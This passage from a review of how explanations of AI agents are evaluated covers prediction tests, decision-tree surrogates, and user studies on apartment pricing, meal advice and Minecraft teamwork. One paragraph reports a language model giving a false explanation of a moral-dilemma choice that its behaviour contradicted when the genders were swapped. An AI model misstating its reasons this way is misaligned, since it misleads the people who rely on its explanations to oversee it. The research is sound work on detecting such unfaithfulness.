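Someone who understood the explanation can still make a wrong prediction because they misjudged the scene. Suppose a viewer of the highway clips has to judge three facts by eye, such as whether the car ahead is close, and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the viewer will get all three right only about 86% of the time, even with a perfect understanding of the rules.

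Researchers could separate these errors by asking people what they saw before asking for a prediction. If a participant says that the left lane is free when it isn't, and then correctly applies the rule for a free lane, the mistake is in what they saw. Describing the traffic in words would avoid such mistakes, but the test would then leave out a difficulty that real passengers face.

People may also lack knowledge that the explanation assumes. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) in which a language model determines that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. A reader who understands this explanation perfectly still can't predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to the bill.

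Some errors are unavoidable because the agent doesn't always act the same way. Mayne and colleagues asked one language model the same questions repeatedly and calculated that a reader who always knew its most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%. The gain from the model's explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounted for some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it.

This supports using the prediction test to compare formats. If people are randomly assigned to a tree or a paragraph and watch the same clips, misjudged scenes and random actions should affect both groups about equally. They lower both groups' scores and make differences harder to detect, but they shouldn't favour either format.

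### Understanding a surrogate that is wrong about the agent

If the explanation describes a surrogate, people can understand it and still be wrong about the agent. Suppose the surrogate matches the agent in 90% of states and readers follow it correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| | Reader follows the surrogate correctly | Reader makes a mistake |
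|---|---|---|
| Surrogate matches the agent | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Surrogate differs from the agent | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Readers predict the right action by following the surrogate in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. In another 9.5%, they follow the surrogate correctly but predict the wrong action because the surrogate is wrong. These cases make up about two thirds of the remaining 14.5%, so a better format could do little to prevent most of the errors. A few of the readers' mistakes will also lead them to the right action by luck.

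The independence assumption matters little here. The 85.5% would rise to 90% if readers made mistakes only where the surrogate was wrong, and fall to 85% if they made mistakes only where it was right.

Real surrogates vary in how closely they match their agents. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) fitted decision trees to four agents. The tree matched the agent's action 94.1% of the time in the pole-balancing task and 80.3% of the time in a simplified strategy game. Readers who followed these trees correctly 95% of the time would predict the agent's action correctly about 89% of the time in the pole-balancing task and 76% in the strategy game.

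Researchers can separate the two sources of error by scoring every answer twice, once against the surrogate's action to see whether people understood the explanation, and once against the agent's action to see whether the explanation helped them predict the agent. In the example, the scores would be 95% and 85.5%, not counting answers that were wrong about the surrogate but happened to match the agent.

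A correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation gave the agent's real reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each language model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gains in prediction were almost as large, at 28% to 33% instead of 30% to 36%, so most of the benefit didn't require the model's own explanation. The other model may have used the same criteria, and its explanation could then have been true of both. But the prediction test alone can't show whether an explanation is true or only plausible.

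A prediction test can catch some false explanations. In a moral dilemma, the language model GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who understood and believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model being explained, led all five language models serving as readers to the wrong prediction.

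### Predicting goals and plans instead

Gyevnar and Towers call for tests of what people do, as well as surveys of their opinions, and argue that each test should match the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from a passenger deciding whether to trust a car.

Predicting the next action may be a poor test of explanations for some purposes. A developer might have to read hundreds of explanations and still not see the agent's overall strategy. The test also excludes explanations that name the next action, because they give away the answer, even though some users need them. For example, a passenger may find "the car is about to brake for the truck" very useful.

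Their alternatives have drawbacks too. The questions in the table are invented examples for the highway car.

| What people predict | Example question | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the car brake or change lanes? | Easy to check in any setting | Easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Overall goal | Is the car trying to save time or fuel? | Still works when the situation varies | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
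| Sub-goal | Is the car preparing to overtake or to leave the highway? | Useful for long tasks | There is no agreed way to establish the true sub-goal |
| Effect of a change | What would have to differ for the car to keep going? | Easy to check in any setting | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computing |

Asking people what the agent's goal is addresses the objection that they can follow rules without understanding what the rules are for. But this question can't fairly test an explanation that states the goal, because readers can repeat it. Asking what the agent would do if the situation changed only partly addresses the objection, because a reader with a complete decision tree can find the answer by following a different branch. Gyevnar and Towers note that trees have an advantage on such questions.

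Gyevnar and Towers illustrate these tests with an invented game but don't try them on people. They recommend a group that receives no explanation, which would show how much people can guess. For some studies, they suggest giving this group a plain description of the agent's next action, to check whether an explanation adds anything to the description.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people chose which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The goals included surviving and deliberately losing a life. With some explanations, accuracy was close to chance for three of the four goals. With SARFA, a method that highlights important parts of the screen, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that an agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat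 dots. This suggests that people were misled rather than just guessing, which an average score would not have shown.

The CausalXRL study asked people to predict plans, which lie between single actions and overall goals. The agent played MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight. Its explanations were graphs with arrows between quantities such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy units. A negative number on an arrow meant more of one unit would reduce the number of another. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller describe these graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not accounts of its internal reasoning.

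The participants were eight experienced strategy-game players, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. In one question, the enemy was about to build heavy units, and players had to predict the agent's response. There were eight possible plans, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. Each player answered different questions with and without a graph. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it, although players could look back at earlier positions and see how much each feature had influenced the agent.

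The result is encouraging but weak. Four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four differences would favour it by chance one time in 16. The researchers call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons. Four correct answers without the graph is far more than random guessing would give, so the players' knowledge of the game probably helped.

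The questions also closely matched what the graphs displayed. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a person could look for the answer by following the arrows from "enemy heavy units". This is much like following a branch of a decision tree, so predicting a plan doesn't necessarily require a deeper understanding than predicting an action. One player recognised that a pair of negative arrows between two kinds of unit represented a trade-off only after the experimenter clarified it. A test that hid the graph and then asked about a new position would better show whether the players had learned the agent's strategy.

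## Do explanations that improve prediction also help people find faults and work with the agent?

Explanations that improve prediction don't reliably help with other tasks. In one set of experiments, people who saw a model's simple formula predicted its outputs better but were usually worse at correcting its serious mistakes. In another, a decision tree improved people's answers about what a robot would do next but did not help them finish a job with it sooner. Explanations designed for finding faults have helped people find faults, but in studies that did not also test prediction.

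### Predicting a price and noticing that it is wrong

A model that estimates apartment prices is much simpler than a driving agent, because it gives one output for one input. That makes it easier to test prediction and error correction in the same people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with such a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, except for small differences on one unusual apartment. The researchers varied how many features the model used (two or eight) and whether people saw its formula or only its prices. The two-feature formula was:

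price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed the model's price, saw the price it actually gave, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's price most accurately (p < 0.001). However, on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's prices, although following it would have improved their estimates.

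The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With a single bathroom the price would be $816,000, so two surplus bathrooms nearly double it. People who had seen a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who had not (p = 0.003). The later experiments varied what people did before they gave their own estimate for this apartment:

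| Experiment | People | Before giving a final estimate, people... | Did seeing a formula make them worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | guessed the model's price, then saw it | Yes |
| 2 (prices a tenth as high) | 750 | guessed the model's price, then saw it | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | gave an estimate of their own, then saw the model's price | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | saw the model's price | Yes |
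| 4, with a warning | 403 | saw the model's price and a warning about the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

Results were weaker for the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first three experiments, seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people deviated from the model's price for this apartment.

Predicting the model well may have been part of the problem. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's price when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed about $1.5 million, which could have pulled their estimate upwards. Those who didn't know it tended to guess the model's price too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. But this can't be the whole explanation, because nobody guessed the model's price in the fourth experiment, and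 knowing the formula still did harm when there was no warning.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning supports this, but it doesn't rule out that seeing the calculation made the price look justified.

The formula did help the researchers find the fault. They read it, saw that it put too much value on bathrooms, and used that to design the unusual apartments. But they were looking for a weakness and had time to think, whereas the participants had to notice it while doing something else.

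### Looking for the cause of a failure

People who know that an agent has failed can use an explanation to search for the reason. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested this with an agent that gathers ingredients in a simple video game and makes coffee from an invented recipe. Their explanations are pictures of the situation in which the agent would have done the right thing. The system produces them in three steps:

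1. It takes the action that the user wanted instead of the one the agent chose.
2. A *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, works out what the wanted action would have led to.
3. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works back from that result to the state in which the agent would have chosen the wanted action.

The researchers trained agents in a fixed kitchen and then changed the kitchen. Seventy people watched videos of four failures and looked at four snapshots from each. Thirty-seven of them also saw a picture of what the agent had expected alongside each snapshot. Participants then tried to identify the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

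| What the researchers did | Correct with expected-state pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures took no longer (3.55 minutes per failure on average, against 3.68) and reported a lower workload. The benefit is large, but the task suited the explanation. Because the agents had learned a single fixed layout, a picture of what an agent expected would often show the kitchen before the tampering, and people could look for the difference. An agent trained in many kitchens would have less definite expectations. The faults were also in the agents' surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show whether such pictures would help people find a bad rule in the policy.

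A prediction test on randomly chosen states can easily miss faults that appear only in rare situations. Finding them requires a way to search for those situations.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for this kind of search. Users describe how a clip should start and end, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car, ends in lane 4", and the system finds matching clips of the agent. In one task, a highway car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to identify triggers of this kind. Eight used the search system, and five browsed a fixed set of 40 clips chosen for importance and variety.

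Amitai and colleagues report that the search group did better, and they saw its members form guesses about the agent and confirm or reject them. With 13 people, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that finding a fault depends on being able to test a suspicion, which people can't do when someone else chooses the prediction questions.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether a prediction test can identify which explanation works better when an AI advises and a person makes the final decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list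 of the ingredients it had recognised.

In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 worked without the AI.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
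| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share preferring this kind, prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring this kind, decision task | 37% | 63% |

Ingredient lists left people more likely to accept bad advice than similar meals did, but this appeared only when Buçinca and colleagues looked at the AI's mistakes separately. The prediction task did not show it. Overall accuracy in the decision task would not have shown it either, because the AI was right three quarters of the time and the figures in the table work out to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues later repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

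This comparison is only limited evidence against prediction tests in general. The prediction task produced a tie, so it missed a difference but did not favor the wrong explanation. It also gave people the true fat content, which the decision task withheld. Someone who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have predicted an AI of this accuracy about 75% of the time, which is better than the participants did. This task may therefore not be a good example of what prediction tests can do.

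*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, in which 286 people answered common-sense questions about imaginary characters with advice from a virtual robot. The advice was wrong in 5 of the 14 main questions. Each person saw one of seven kinds of explanation, including a sentence, a decision tree and a table of probabilities, or none. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust, time taken or how often they accepted the robot's advice. With about 36 people per group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

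Silva and colleagues also wrote a 30-statement questionnaire about explanations. They used the answers to derive a shorter version with three parts, which they call transparency, usability and simulatability. The statements in the simulatability part are consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum), but they measure people's opinion of their own ability. One statement in the full questionnaire reads "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step," and participants did not have to demonstrate that they could.

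Scores on the full questionnaire were only weakly related to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.15) and more closely related to trust (0.56). People who saw no explanations gave an average of 158 points out of 210, compared with 164 for the decision tree. The scores therefore seem to reflect people's general impression of the robot as well as the explanations.

### Working beside a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether a format that helps prediction also helps teamwork. It reports two studies that used the same robot and explanations. In one, people answered questions about the robot, and in the other, they worked with it on a shared job.

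The task was to build a house from 89 pieces in Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the human could build. The robot used one four-leaf decision tree to guess what the human was doing and another to choose its own action based on that guess. People saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current output, or the trees with the active path highlighted.

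In the first study, 48 people watched recordings of the game, which paused every two minutes for questions. Some questions were about the present situation, such as how much wood was in the chest. Others were about which facts the robot took into account. A third group required people to look ahead, and the examples in Paleja and colleagues' supplementary material include what the robot would do next if the human repeated the current action, and what the human could do to make the robot chop wood.

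Explanations did not significantly affect how well people answered questions about the present. Both formats improved people's understanding of how the robot made its choices, the trees more than the phrase. Only the trees led to significantly better answers than no explanation on questions about the future (p < 0.05).

In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could, once with each kind of explanation. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their times for building the house on their own fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

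| What people saw | Questions about what the robot would do | Building time, novices | Building time, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | No significant gain reported | Faster than with no explanation | Slower (both formats combined) |
| Decision trees | Better than with no explanation | No significant gain; slower than with the phrase | Slower (both formats combined) |

So one format helped people predict the robot's actions, and a different one helped them build. The experts also took longer when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one used to pick the robot's action. Even so, people rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its trees than when it explained nothing.

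The results for experts and novices are tentative, because the researchers divided the players into these groups after seeing the data and only 13 were novices. The researchers recruited participants separately for the two studies, so the results can't show whether the people who predicted the robot best also worked best with it. The robot was also easy to work with, because the researchers had used a pilot study to make it cooperative. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do and gained little from reading about it. The trees might have been worth the time to read if the robot had behaved strangely.

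Building time is also a rough measure of teamwork, because a fast player can finish early while ignoring the robot. Gyevnar and Towers suggest counting how often teammates get in each other's way or try to do the same part of the job. These conflicts are harder to measure than time but would show more directly whether people had anticipated the robot.

### Why the gains can fail to carry over

Some explanations take too long to read. With the written rules that Booth and colleagues tested, people needed about half a minute per question, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 900 metres. In the Minecraft job, time spent reading the trees made the building take longer unless it saved at least as much time later. The people who watched recordings didn't have this problem, because the game stopped while they answered. The short phrase may have helped novices because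 it told them the robot's action, so they didn't have to work it out.

Reading an explanation also takes attention. People in the apartment experiments were under no time pressure, but those who saw a formula were more likely to overlook the significance of a third bathroom. In the Minecraft job, people probably lost both time and attention, and the results don't separate the two effects.

A prediction test can hide this drawback because the task centres on the explanation. In a small follow-up, Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to make the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the explanations with similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task but not in the original decision task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made people study them more carefully.

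Over-reliance is a different problem: people accept an agent's choice without checking it enough. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this happened with the ingredient lists, because people found them more demanding and may have trusted the AI to avoid the effort of checking. A prediction test can't detect over-reliance, because the correct answer is whatever the agent does. Asking people how much they trust the agent doesn't reveal it either. In the study with the virtual robot, people who rated the explanations more highly reported more trust but accepted the robot's advice no more often.

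The last difficulty is that a prediction test measures whether people can tell what the agent will do, while finding faults requires judging whether that action is right. For the three-bathroom apartment, $1.5 million was a nearly perfect prediction of the model's output but a very poor estimate of the price. This difficulty would remain even if people read the explanation instantly and checked everything.

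The invented highway policy has a similar weakness. When the car ahead is close and the left lane is full, the car moves into the right lane if it is free, and it may then overtake on the right, which many countries restrict. A reader of the tree could predict the move every time and never realise that it might be illegal, because the tree contains the car's rules but not the traffic laws. An explanation can help the reader find this fault only if the reader already knows the law or the explanation includes it.

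### When prediction is the right test

Prediction is the right measure when people need to anticipate an agent's actions to choose their own. A cyclist beside a self-driving car needs to know whether it is about to turn across the cycle lane. The turn's purpose and whether it is sensible matter much less at that moment. The same is true of a warehouse worker sharing an aisle with a robot.

A test for these people should resemble their situation by having them predict from memory or a brief signal, within a second or two, while doing something else. The highway experiment let people keep the explanation in view, so it provides little evidence about which format a cyclist would remember. A cyclist might do best with a signal that only announces the turn.

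Prediction is also a suitable test for rules that people have to apply themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention decision rules for field workers, who may not have a computer with them. A worker who has to calculate the result needs an explanation that makes it possible to do so correctly, and people did this best with the simple, visible formula.

Someone who supervises an agent has to judge its actions as well as predict them. A safety driver, for example, has to foresee a move in time to stop it and recognise that it is dangerous. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses software for the prediction and leaves the judgement to people. Five students with driving licences watched a simulated car whose predicted path appeared on the screen, and took over when the path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Five people are too few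 to show how well this works, but someone who can see where the car is heading doesn't have to work it out from a tree.
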